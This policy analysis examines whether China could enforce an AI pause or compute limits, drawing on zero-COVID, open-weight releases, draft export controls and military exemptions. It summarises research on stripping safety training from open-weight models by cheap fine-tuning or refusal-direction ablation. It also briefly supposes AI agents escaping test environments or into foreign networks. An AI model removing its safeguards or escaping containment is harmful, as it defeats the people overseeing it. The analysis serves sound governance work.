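For two years the policy did what the leadership wanted. *Excess mortality in Wuhan city and other parts of China* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared deaths registered among more than 300 million people with a prediction based on earlier years. From January to March 2020, the death rate was 56% above the prediction in the three Wuhan districts studied and slightly below it outside Hubei. Most of the researchers worked for the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention or its local branches, but they don't seem to have hidden bad results. They reported nearly 6,000 more deaths in Wuhan than in the same months of 2019, well above the city's official COVID toll of about 3,870.

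By December 2022 China had officially recorded little more than 5,000 COVID deaths, according to Frontline. The true number was probably higher, but China had avoided the overwhelmed hospitals seen in many other countries.

The costs of zero-COVID rose sharply in 2022. That spring, Shanghai confined most of its 25 million residents to their homes for about two months, and many ran short of food. China's economy grew only 0.4% year on year in the second quarter and about 3% over the whole year, against a target of about 5.5%. That 2.5-point shortfall was worth nearly 3 trillion yuan, more than twice the official 2025 value of the core AI industry, 1.2 trillion yuan. The comparison is loose, because a property slump also slowed growth and the two figures measure different things. Still, the leadership accepted a loss at least as large as the immediate cost of an AI pause, since a pause would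 leave existing AI products on sale.

Local governments paid most of the direct costs of zero-COVID. Guangdong's spending rose from 30.3 billion yuan in 2020 to 71 billion in 2022, and totaled 146.8 billion over the three years, according to Caixin's *Guangdong Racks Up $22 Billion Bill Funding 'Zero Covid'* (2023). China Economic Review's *COVID curbs cost Chinese provinces over $50 billion* puts the provinces' total for 2022 at no less than 352 billion yuan, although some hadn't disclosed their spending.

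Some local governments ran out of money to carry out zero-COVID before the policy ended. A local leader in Beijing told Reuters that by the second half of 2022 his sub-district of more than 100,000 people could no longer pay testing companies and security firms (*How China's new No.2 hastened the end of Xi's zero-COVID policy*).

An AI pause wouldn't have this problem. If Beijing put 40 inspectors in each of 50 companies, at a million yuan a year per inspector, it would spend 2 billion yuan a year, less than 3% of what Guangdong alone spent on COVID in 2022.

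### The outbreak that Wuhan didn't report

Before COVID, China had built a system to stop local officials from hiding an epidemic. Officials had concealed cases of SARS, a related disease, in 2002 and 2003. From 2004, hospitals could therefore report infections online, directly to Beijing. More than 8,200 officials took part in a drill in July 2019, according to a New York Times investigation in the NZ Herald. That year Gao Fu, the head of China CDC, said there would never be another SARS incident.

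Doctors in Wuhan began seeing an unexplained pneumonia that December. Their hospitals let local health officials decide what to report, and the officials kept the cases out of the national system. By 30 December the city's disease-control offices had counted 25 patients. Gao learned of the outbreak that day from social media. The first cases went into the system on 3 January.

Wuhan then kept the numbers down by defining the disease narrowly. From 3 January it counted only patients who had been to a particular seafood market or had close contact with a patient who had. But Dali Yang, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, told Peaple (2024, *Dali Yang*) that the first cluster a doctor officially reported had included a family of three with no link to the market. For most of the first half of January, while the city held its annual political meetings, officials said there were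 no new confirmed infections. They announced 4 cases on 18 January, 17 on 19 January and 136 on 20 January.

Michael Swaine, who studied China's crisis management, writes that the government moved with "at times ruthless efficiency" once the top leadership grasped the danger. That efficiency didn't help during the weeks when leaders in Beijing were unaware of what officials in Wuhan knew.

China has since tried to make concealment harder. Laws passed in 2025 protect people who report outbreaks and let officials take the strictest measures before anyone has identified the cause of a disease. Hospitals must report warning signs such as unusual numbers of patients at fever clinics, and the authorities monitor online drug sales. Yang (2026), in *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?*, thinks that China probably would, but that officials may still suffer for reporting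 bad news to their superiors. He also argues that the deepest reforms had to wait until zero-COVID ended, because the policy's legitimacy rested on stories of success.

A duty to report AI incidents could fail in the same way as the disease-reporting system, even if reports could go directly to Beijing. If an agent broke out of a test environment, its developer and the city government might agree to call it a configuration error, which nobody would have to report. The new disease rules partly address this problem by using data on drug sales, which a hospital can't control. An AI regulator could similarly collect reports from cloud providers and from the owners of computers that an agent had attacked.

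### One target above all others

After Wuhan, local officials had more reason to fear an outbreak than the harm done by preventing one. They had daily counts of infections but not of missed cancer treatments.

Taipei Times (2022) reported that in March 2022 Xi asked for the greatest effect at the least cost, the first time he had stressed limiting the damage. Shanghai's long lockdown began within weeks. The Diplomat (2022) reported that officials there and elsewhere put up barricades, sprayed disinfectant indiscriminately and killed pets. Some residents' committees reportedly kept people locked in for longer than the official guidelines allowed. The Diplomat (2023) cited news reports of people killing themselves after they could not get treatment for conditions other than COVID.

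Xi's instruction shows how hard it is for the centre to moderate a policy after telling officials that one number matters most. Officials who read it still had to decide which mistake was more likely to end their careers. In an AI pause, the same calculation would lead city officials to interfere with businesses that only wanted to run existing models. Those businesses would then join the laboratories in asking for the pause to end, so overzealous enforcement could shorten the pause.

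### Red codes for bank customers

Officials also used the health codes for purposes unrelated to health. In 2022 several small rural banks in Henan province stopped letting customers withdraw their savings. When depositors travelled to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to protest that June, their codes turned red and they couldn't move around the city.

Investigators found that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors. Two senior officials in the city's pandemic command made the decision, according to Shine's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama*. One was a deputy secretary of the party committee that oversees the police and courts, and the other ran the local Communist Youth League. Reuters' *Chinese officials punished for changing health codes of bank depositors* (2022) reported that the authorities punished them and three subordinates, but only after depositors had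 complained publicly. Three weeks later, more depositors found their codes had turned red. Many of the codes went green again as soon as their owners phoned the city's hotline, according to Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022).

To enforce an AI pause, Beijing would need to give someone the power to cut off a data centre quickly, on suspicion. A city could use that power against a company that was in a dispute with the mayor's friends or that hosted material the police disliked. Companies that expected this would be less willing to tell the government where their chips were. The Henan officials held positions in an emergency command that few people could question, but had no special technical authority. An AI emergency command might be just as hard to question.

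### How the policy ended

The controls stopped working because the virus changed. For an outbreak to shrink, each infected person has to infect fewer than one other person on average. If nobody is immune and each infected person would infect an average of R others without controls, the controls have to prevent a fraction of those infections greater than 1 − 1/R. The South China Morning Post gives values of R for the variants that China faced.

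| Variant | People each case would infect | Share of infections that controls must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Delta, Guangzhou, 2021 | 3.2 | 69% |
| Omicron, Tianjin, January 2022 | 8.2 | 88% |
| Omicron, around the end of 2022 | 10 to 18 | 90% to 94% |

Officials who let through a fifth of infections could therefore contain Delta but not Omicron. By late 2021, many of China's leading medical experts worried that the policy was unsustainable, according to AP's *Ignoring experts, China's sudden zero-COVID exit cost lives*. Asia Society's *China's Political-Economy, Foreign and Security Policy* recounts that when the head of the World Health Organization publicly called it unsustainable in May 2022, Beijing told him to stop making "irresponsible remarks".

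According to the official account, summarised by The Spectator, the leadership discussed loosening the controls on 10 November 2022. Two weeks later, a fire killed ten people in a locked-down building in Urumqi that barriers had made harder to escape, according to Global Voices' *China faces a rough road ahead for ending its zero-COVID policies* (2022). Asia Times' *How China fell into its zero-Covid trap* (2022) reported that tens of thousands of people then protested in major cities and on some 75 university campuses. Daily cases peaked near 40,000. On 7 December the government lifted nearly all its controls.

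An analysis in China Leadership Monitor concludes that Omicron and the economic damage probably mattered most to Xi, and the protests less. The date of the November meeting fits that view. Zheng's *How political and economic pressure led to Beijing's abrupt U-turn on zero-Covid* cites sources who said that leaders of the richest provinces had also reported dire conditions.

About nine in ten people in mainland China caught the virus within weeks. China CDC confirmed about 81,000 hospital deaths between 9 December and 30 January, or roughly one for every 16,000 infections. That rate is implausibly low for a country where many old people lacked booster shots, and it excludes everyone who died at home.

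Independent researchers have instead estimated excess deaths, which are deaths from any cause beyond the number expected in normal times. *Excess mortality in Mainland China* (Fung, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the published estimates, four of which are national.

| National estimate | Method | People and period covered | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Internet searches about mourning and funerals | Everyone, December to February | 713,000 |
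| Raphson and Lipsitch | Obituaries from academic institutions | City dwellers, December and January | 917,000 |
| Jha and colleagues | Survey asking about deaths in the family | Everyone, December and January | 1.35 million |
| Xiao and colleagues | Obituaries and internet searches | People aged 30 or over, December and January | 1.87 million |

These estimates are 9 to 23 times the official count, but they are very uncertain. Xiao and colleagues give a range of 0.7 to 4.4 million. The researchers couldn't consult national death records, and Fung and colleagues rate all four studies at high risk of bias. Two Chinese studies that did use official records support a large wave. In one district of Shanghai, the registers showed 20,990 deaths in eleven weeks, when about 7,650 would have been normal.

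Even so, the policy may have saved lives overall. Huang and colleagues, in *Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic*, estimate that about 1.48 million fewer people than expected died while it was in force. Subtracting the excess deaths after it ended leaves about 767,000 lives saved, though they warn that their figures may be imprecise.

The government could have reduced the death toll by making better use of the time under zero-COVID. Even before Omicron, two doses of a widely used Chinese vaccine cut the risk of death among people over 80 by only about 55%. Beijing didn't approve the foreign mRNA vaccines for most of its citizens, while local governments spent heavily on testing.

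### What would wear out an AI pause

An AI pause would burden ordinary people much less than zero-COVID did. Beijing would have to control a few dozen companies, some research institutes and the data centres they use. Nobody would go hungry or miss medical treatment, and mass protests seem very unlikely.

But cheating on an AI pause would be much harder to detect than a COVID infection. An infected person often feels ill, a test can confirm the infection within hours, and an outbreak that officials miss soon fills hospitals. A secret training run can finish without anyone outside the laboratory noticing. Zero-COVID's workers and methods wouldn't help much, because a grid worker can see whether a resident has left his flat but can't tell what a data centre is computing. *Pandemic State-Building* (An and Zhang, 2024) argues that the pandemic permanently expanded the Chinese government's ability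 to track individuals. In an AI pause, that ability would be most useful for watching a small number of researchers.

Leaders would also find it harder to show that the sacrifice was worthwhile. In 2020 and 2021 Chinese people could compare their few deaths with hundreds of thousands in the United States. If an AI pause prevented a disaster, leaders would have no such evidence to show. Unless other countries paused too, every stronger American model would make the Chinese pause look like a mistake, and companies and generals would say so. Zero-COVID faced a milder version of this pressure in 2022, when other countries had reopened. Wang Huiyao, who runs a Beijing think tank, told The Star that China ended the policy more to join a global trend than because of economic pressure (*Why China's zero-Covid U-turn has cast a 'long shadow'*, 2023).

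Better training methods could weaken a pause much as Omicron weakened zero-COVID. Suppose new methods halve the computing needed for a given level of ability every year. A model that took 10^26 operations at the start would take an eighth of that after three years. Its developer would need about 3,600 of the chips in the earlier example instead of 29,000, and 5 megawatts instead of 40. Foreign laboratories might keep publishing such methods even if Chinese ones stopped. Inspectors would have to search for ever smaller clusters to get the same result, and the search would disrupt more ordinary businesses each year.

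A pause would therefore need a plan for using the time and for ending. Safety research would be the equivalent of vaccination. If the government spent three years tracking chips while neglecting that research, laboratories might all resume at once with more efficient methods and no better idea of how to control their models.

### Three years of obedience and a sudden end

In *China after zero-COVID*, Qian Liu (2022) saw both the long enforcement and the overnight reversal as signs that China could carry out major policies. Other observers saw weakness. According to ChinaSource's *The Collapse of Zero-COVID*, China analyst Anne Stevenson-Yang called the exit a "quiet, internal revolt" against Xi's personal rule. In an abstract published in UC Irvine's *COVID-19 in China* (2025), Lynette Ong of the University of Toronto argues that many citizens began to doubt the party's ability to protect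 them.

The evidence on obedience favours Liu. Most people complied for more than two years, and compliance didn't visibly decline while the controls were working. By the time large numbers of people defied the policy, it was already failing against Omicron. So zero-COVID gives little support to the idea that a costly Chinese order weakens simply because time passes.

Zero-COVID suggests that Beijing is bad at adjusting a policy that Xi Jinping has made his own. Officials were exploring a gradual exit in March 2022, but the government kept the controls for nine more months and then dropped nearly all of them at once. Xi's backing for an AI pause would similarly discourage officials from telling him that it was failing.

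China therefore looks able to enforce a two- or three-year pause on its large companies, provided its leaders continued to think the pause was working. If rivals carried on, the leaders would probably abandon it sooner, and they would do so before the companies openly rebelled. Other governments might get little warning, since zero-COVID ended only 27 days after the November meeting.

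## Open-weight models that cannot be recalled

Most of China's leading AI companies publish the weights, or trained parameters, of their models. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using and altering the models whatever Beijing later decides, even if every Chinese laboratory stops work.

### After the weights are out

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has more than two trillion parameters. At half a byte each, two trillion parameters make a one-terabyte file of weights, which fits on a portable drive and takes a little over two hours to upload on a one-gigabit connection. Running the model would take about two servers with eight H100s each, whereas a training run of 2 × 10^25 operations would occupy 5,800 chips for 100 days.

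A developer can do little once a model's weights have spread. In 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for access, but about a week after the launch someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but others kept circulating. Similarly, Beijing could order Alibaba to remove its Qwen models from download sites, but it couldn't find all the copies on private machines in China, let alone those abroad.

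People who have a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and further training can reverse this. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) spent less than $200 and used a single chip to retrain a Meta model until it refused only about 1% of harmful requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) removed safeguards without retraining. In each of 13 open models, including some of Alibaba's, they found one pattern of internal activity that accompanied refusals. When they blocked it, the models largely stopped refusing and otherwise worked about as well as before.

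Beijing has already lost control of one safeguard in a model whose weights were published. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to avoid subjects such as the Tiananmen massacre or give the official line on them. Four weeks later Perplexity, an American search company, released a retrained version called R1 1776 that answered questions about these subjects. The CAC checks political content most carefully, but it could not enforce its rules on a copy in California.

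A company can make safeguards harder to remove by leaving dangerous material out of the original training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training small models without texts on biological threats. Further training on 300 million tokens about the subject did not give the models the missing knowledge, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety firm Fangcun AI, thinks the same approach works fairly well against cyberattacks. He told Ding and Anderson (*Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*) that it was "not perfect" and that no current method could eliminate a model's risk.

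Making a released model more capable also takes far less computing than creating it. DeepSeek built R1, which works through problems step by step, on top of its earlier model V3. By DeepSeek's figures, V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours to train, and turning it into R1 took about 147,000 more, or 5% as many. During this second stage, an experimental version went from solving 15.6% of the problems in an American mathematics competition to solving more than 70%. The main runs used 512 chips and lasted less than 12 days in total, so they could have finished before an inspector arranged a visit. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, they would have drawn about 0.7 megawatts.

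Companies now spend a larger share of their computing on this kind of training, so 5% is probably too low for a model made in 2026. The method also seems to rely heavily on abilities the model gained in its original training. Someone who wanted a much stronger model would eventually have to train a new one on thousands of chips, and Beijing could still prevent that.

| Activity after a release | What a later Chinese limit could do |
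|---|---|
| Training a larger model from scratch in China | Stop it, if inspectors find the run |
| Publishing a company's next model | Stop it in most cases, since the companies are well known |
| Offering a released model to the Chinese public | Stop most of it, through the CAC |
| Retraining a released model in China | Stop the largest projects |
| Using a released model privately in China | Very little |
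| Using or retraining a released model abroad | Nothing, without help from other governments |

The timing of a limit matters a great deal because every model that Chinese companies publish before a pause raises the level of ability still available to everyone during it.

### How much China has already released

Alibaba's Qwen models are probably the most widely copied. In a spring 2026 review of its platform, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 models that others had derived from Qwen. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese models made up about 17% of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones. Downloads are a rough measure of use, because one company's servers may fetch the same model thousands of times and copies passed between colleagues aren't counted.

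The released models are also getting bigger. ChinaTalk lists four Chinese models with more than two trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.ai all have models near or above one trillion, and their next models may well exceed two trillion.

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. The Straits Times reported that Chinese start-ups significantly narrowed the gap during the summer, so the delay may now be shorter. If it is still about seven months, an ability that an American company offers only through its own servers could be available for anyone to download within a year, as long as Chinese companies keep publishing the weights of their best models.

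Open models also suit criminal hackers, who can run them on their own machines, where no company is watching, and change the settings. Researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries, Ding and Anderson reported. If DeepSeek had offered the model only through its own servers, it could have closed the hackers' accounts.

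### What Announcement No. 48 would change

The export restrictions that the commerce and science ministries drafted in October are the closest Beijing has come to controlling the release of weights. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) ("Announcement No. 48") proposes adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. The draft would prohibit the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) ("Revising the technology export catalogue, part one") by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

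A large model that met any one of the three criteria (10^26 operations, two trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking) would need a licence. The requirement would cover the weights and things that companies usually keep private even when they publish weights, such as source code, intermediate versions of the model and methods for speeding up training.

The prohibited list includes AI that writes malicious code and keeps altering it to avoid detection, if the AI reaches set performance thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. It also includes large models trained on "core data", China's most sensitive official data category, according to *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a summary by the American law firm Akin.

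The draft wouldn't apply to AI technology already in the public domain through open release or academic publication. The treatment of new releases would depend on how the model reached foreign users. A ministry spokesperson said in answers published by IT之家 that the main question is whether the technology itself leaves China.

| How foreigners would get a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
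|---|---|
| Through an app, a website or an API (a link from the customer's software to the company's) | No licence |
| As a lightweight version on their own device | No licence |
| From a copy on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
| By downloading newly published weights | Automatic licence |
| As a copy that a foreign customer runs on its own servers | Ordinary licence |

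According to Xinhua, the ministry says exports under an automatic licence could go ahead almost as soon as a company reports them. But China has no procedure yet for issuing automatic licences for technology, and Colville found that those for imported goods usually take ten working days.

The catalogue is still a draft, but a temporary registration requirement took effect on the day of the announcement. A company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign control, as Manus would have. The ministry can add other cases by notice. The requirement also covers exports that had begun but weren't finished by 16 October. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with such a registration system.

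It isn't clear whether a company must register before publishing weights openly, because the release has no specific foreign recipient. The form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases, according to ChinaTalk. Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, a system that helps models run more efficiently. Colville points out that DeepInfer might count as a listed technology, because the draft covers methods for speeding up models and DeepInfer supports a model that ranked first on a popular usage leaderboard. Companies have to decide for themselves whether they must register.

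The ministries had apparently not adopted the revised catalogue by early December 2026. The comment period ended on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (3 December 2026) still describes the changes as proposed. An earlier revision, on battery technology, took from January to July 2025, so a wait of several more months would be normal.

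### Safety, trade secrets and bargaining

The ministry's official reason for the draft is safety. The spokesperson said non-state actors or malicious entities might use some of the listed technologies against sensitive systems. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), a state-media commentary, describes the uncontrolled spread of advanced technology as the real danger. The ban on malicious-code systems supports this explanation, as does a proposed ban in the biomedical part on methods for genetically altering dangerous microbes. The ministries also seem to have borrowed the threshold of 10^26 operations from American rules written for safety and security, including Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

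Safety concerns don't explain why the ministry treats open releases leniently. A company would need an ordinary licence to give one foreign bank a copy of a restricted model, but only an automatic licence to release the same model to everyone. If the ministry were mainly worried about dangerous models spreading, it would presumably be strictest about exports that nobody can reverse.

Much of the list looks more like an attempt to protect trade secrets. It covers chip designs, memory chips and methods for linking more than 10,000 AI chips, none of which would help a hacker much. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* said the catalogue had to prevent the "outflow of core technologies" now that China exports technology as well as importing it. A company that publishes weights gives away part of its work but can keep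 its training data and code secret, and the draft is stricter about some of that secret material. Xi treats protecting trade secrets and protecting national security as one aim. ChinaTalk notes that he told a party study session in 2020 that protecting intellectual property affects national security.

The third explanation is that Beijing wants something to bargain with. In 2020 it added algorithms to the catalogue after the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok, which gave it a say in any sale of the app. UDN, a Taiwanese outlet, described the new draft as retaliation for American restrictions on AI chips. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura said Beijing was signalling that steadier relations with the West "do not mean it will stand still", according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. American officials had recently tried something similar. The Vietnamese provincial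 newspaper Báo Quảng Ninh reported in *Trung Quốc siết chặt xuất khẩu công nghệ trí tuệ nhân tạo* ("China tightens exports of AI technology") that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop foreigners using two of its strongest models, then lifted the restriction.

The ministry denies that it is aiming at any country and calls the revision routine. Models would also be a weaker bargaining chip than rare earths, the metals whose export Beijing restricted in 2025. Foreign factories use up rare earths and have to order more, but foreign users can keep running a model they have already downloaded, so Beijing could only threaten to withhold future models.

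The list's cyber ban looks like a safety measure, and its controls on chip design look like protection for Chinese industry. Automatic licences for open releases suggest that the leadership still wants Chinese models to spread. The rule would not do much to restrain AI development unless the leadership changed its mind about that.

### Getting round the thresholds

Because the draft covers only exports, it wouldn't help Beijing keep a promise about a compute ceiling. Alibaba could train a model with 10^27 operations in Hangzhou and sell access to it worldwide through an API without a licence.

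Labs could easily avoid the parameter threshold because they choose how many parameters their models have. ChinaTalk suggests they might aim for just under two trillion.

The compute threshold of 10^26 operations misses most of what Chinese companies currently make. Many of their models save computing by using only a small part of the network for each token. The larger Qwen 3.8 has 2.4 trillion parameters, and its full name, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, implies that it uses about 95 billion of them per token. If Alibaba trained it on 30 trillion tokens, the rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token gives 1.7 × 10^25 operations, about a sixth of the threshold. Alibaba would have needed about 175 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

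The ranking criterion is the hardest to predict. Officials could rank models by overall performance, safety, efficiency or customer use, and ChinaTalk warns that ranking by use might bring in weaker models that are merely popular. The criterion could also miss the most important releases. According to Akin, it applies if a model ranks in the top ten when the company exports it, but a model that nobody outside the company has tried might not appear in any ranking on the day its weights are released.

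Companies also have a reason to publish quickly, because whatever is public before the new catalogue takes effect stays exempt. A laboratory with a nearly finished model above the threshold could keep it exempt by releasing it early, perhaps with less safety testing. Any promise to limit releases from a future date would create the same incentive. Beijing could reduce this incentive by making the limit apply from the day of the announcement, as it did with registration.

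### A gate that Beijing could close

The catalogue would still give Beijing a power it lacks now, because no agency has a routine procedure for approving the publication of a model's weights. Once companies needed an export licence to publish, the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) could require a safety test first, for example by the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The ministry has used its licensing power before. Colville notes that it disrupted the world's supply of rare earths in 2025 by processing ordinary licences slowly.

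Beijing would find a licensing requirement for open-weight releases easier to enforce than most limits on AI development. A company that publishes weights wants people to know about it, so the Ministry of Commerce would hear of an unlicensed release within hours. The ministry couldn't recall the weights, but it could punish a company with staff and property in China, so most companies would probably apply for a license. An employee who leaked weights anonymously, as someone did with LLaMA, would be harder to deter.

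Local loyalties could weaken the procedure. Under rules from 2009, provincial commerce departments handle licences for restricted technology, so officials in Zhejiang might be judging Alibaba, the province's most famous company. They would also depend heavily on what the company told them. The draft would exempt some models trained on "important data", a less sensitive official category than core data, if it made up no more than 0.1% of the training data. An official could hardly verify that share without searching the data.

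Registration would give the government a list of models that companies consider powerful enough to fall under the draft. According to the announcement, exporters must mainly report their identity, the recipient, and the technology's type, purpose and value. Those details would help Beijing see where Chinese technology is going, but an inspector checking a compute limit would also need to know how many chips a company had used and for how long. A company that kept its best model in China wouldn't appear on the list.

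Some companies changed their releases within weeks of the announcement. Ding and Anderson reported in November that Alibaba had unveiled its newest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. Tencent removed some cyber abilities from its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The draft had no legal force as an export ban at that point. Chinese companies may respond to signals from Beijing well before they have to, which would make a limit on releases easier to enforce.

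But the companies also had other motives. Alibaba had kept the weights of some earlier flagship models private, and a company earns more from customers who can't run its model themselves. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November that models would soon reach a point "where it's actually possible to do harm", so he may have wanted the changes anyway. Z.ai had reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights in August, two months before the announcement.

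If more companies follow Alibaba and offer their best models only as services on their own machines, Beijing will be able to enforce later limits on more of those models, because it can order a company to shut down a service. But the draft doesn't require a licence for selling access to such a service abroad, so MOFCOM would learn less about those models than about published ones.

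## Whether limits would bind the army and the security services

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) takes its orders from the Central Military Commission (CMC), which Xi chairs, and the defence ministry mostly deals with foreign armed forces. MIIT or the CAC might be able to impose a compute limit on Alibaba, but neither could impose one on a military laboratory unless the CMC gave a matching order.

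### Laws that stop at the barracks

Several of the laws that a civilian AI regulator would rely on leave military matters to the Central Military Commission (CMC). Under the Cybersecurity Law, the commission makes separate rules for the security of military networks. The Data Security Law of 2021 gives it the same power over military data, though its rules must be "in accordance with this Law". The Biosecurity Law, which tightened control of risky research after the birth of gene-edited babies in China, also leaves the army's biological work to the commission. The CMC publishes few of its rules, so outsiders can't tell whether they are stricter or laxer than the civilian ones.

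None of the AI rules in force clearly covers military use. The 2023 generative AI measures apply to services offered to the public, so they don't cover a program that picks targets for a missile brigade. The comprehensive AI law that the NDRC promised in November could cover the army, but judging by the other laws, it would probably contain another clause leaving military use to the CMC. The European Union's AI Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes.

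Unlike the army, the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, belongs to the State Council, so a civilian AI law could cover it on paper. But the National Intelligence Law of 2017 lets intelligence agencies require companies and citizens to help them. Suppose the CAC ordered a laboratory to stop training, and state-security officers then secretly asked it for a model that was better at breaking into foreign networks. The laboratory's manager would probably obey the officers, who have the power to detain people, and the CAC might never find out.

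Beijing can issue rules that cover both soldiers and civilians. In 2023 the State Council and the Central Military Commission jointly issued regulations on drone flights, which took effect in January 2024. A limit on AI could take the same form, but the generals would then help write it, and they would have a strong interest in exceptions.

### How the army gets its AI

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), gets much of its AI from the commercial sector. Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, studied nearly 3,000 AI-related contract awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Large state-owned defence groups won many of the contracts, but most of the suppliers with more than one contract were companies or institutes that declared no state ownership, and many of these were young firms.

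DeepSeek's models appear often in these records. Reuters reported in October 2025 that it had found about a dozen PLA tenders from that year mentioning DeepSeek and only one mentioning Alibaba's Qwen. Norinco, a state arms maker, had shown a military vehicle that it said drove itself using DeepSeek. Researchers at a university in Xi'an claimed that their DeepSeek-based laboratory system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which they said would take human planners 48 hours. Some other known uses are mundane, such as helping doctors in military hospitals.

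A tender that names DeepSeek doesn't prove that the company works for the army, because DeepSeek's weights are public and a contractor can install a model without telling the company. A senior American official claimed in June 2025 that DeepSeek was willingly helping China's military and intelligence services, but Reuters couldn't verify the claim. The army has used American models in the same way. In 2024 researchers, some of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, described a military intelligence tool they had built on Meta's Llama, although Meta's licence forbids military use.

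Some universities also do military research. The National University of Defense Technology in Changsha reports to the Central Military Commission, and its engineers built Tianhe-2, the world's fastest supercomputer from 2013 to 2016. Seven civilian universities with long ties to the arms industry, including Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology, also do a lot of defence research. They belong to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which would probably define a compute threshold, so the ministry would be limiting its own universities as well as private companies.

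In 2018 the CMC's science and technology commission also set up a rapid-response team in Shenzhen to find commercial products that the armed forces could use, much as the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit does in Silicon Valley. Such a team could help the CMC enforce a limit by telling it which laboratories were doing the most advanced work, but the team's job is to obtain that work for the army to use.

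### Carrying on under a military contract

If a pause applied only to civilians, the army could still train a frontier model at one of its own institutes or give a commercial laboratory a secret contract to continue development. The second looks more likely, because the known military projects mostly adapt models that others have trained. Nothing public suggests that a PLA institute has trained a model near the frontier.

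Money wouldn't be much of an obstacle for the army, since the chips for a run of 10^26 operations would cost about 0.3% of China's official defence budget for 2025. It would have more trouble finding the chips and the people who know how to use them. Reuters found that over two years the defence university and the seven civilian ones had filed 35 patent applications that mentioned Nvidia's A100 chip and 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. Military researchers evidently use much the same hardware as everyone else. But after Washington stopped Intel from supplying an upgrade to the Tianhe-2 supercomputer in 2015, the defence university designed its own replacement.

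A civilian pause would make the army's shortages of chips and researchers easier to solve. Companies would have chips they could no longer use for training, and their best researchers would have less to do. An army contract would let the same team continue the same work in the same building. Because the contract would be secret, a civilian inspector who found the cluster running might have no right to ask what it was being used for, and a company cheating for its own benefit could claim to have such a contract.

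The same dependence gives Beijing some control. A military project would need dozens of experienced engineers, and most such engineers work for companies the state already watches closely. To find out whether one of its services was running such a project, the CMC could start by checking where those engineers were working.

A compute ceiling would be less of a problem for the army than a pause would be. Adapting a released model takes a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations, so the army could keep doing most of what it is known to do with AI. The intelligence services might object more, because the strongest models are now good at finding ways into computer systems and each new generation could be more useful to them.

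### Whether the army tells the civilians

Two incidents raised doubts about how much China's civilian officials know of what the army is doing. On 11 January 2007 the PLA fired a missile at an old Chinese weather satellite about 865 kilometres up and broke it into more than 3,000 pieces large enough to track. Foreign governments protested, but the foreign ministry didn't confirm the test until 23 January. Bates Gill and Martin Kleiber argued in *Foreign Affairs* that year that the army had probably gone ahead without consulting the diplomats. The army is much less likely to have acted against the wishes of Hu Jintao, then president, because he chaired the CMC and the programme had been through earlier tests. He may have approved the weapon without knowing the date of the test or thinking about the debris.

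The second incident was the balloon that crossed the United States in early 2023. The foreign ministry called it a civilian weather airship that had blown off course and expressed regret, and Washington called it a spy balloon and shot it down on 4 February. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, had already put off a visit to Beijing that both governments wanted. President Biden later said Xi had been upset because "he didn't know it was there". Biden may have been trying to help Xi save face, and Chinese officials have never confirmed his account. But it would be odd for Xi to have knowingly sent a balloon over Montana days before Blinken was due.

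The army didn't disobey an order in either case, so the two cases are weak evidence that it would defy a limit on AI. They are more relevant to incident notification, the easiest of the four commitments. The civilians answering the incident channel might not know that a military AI agent had escaped into a foreign network, and might deny it in good faith for the first few days. The channel may also go unused. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the Americans shot the balloon down.

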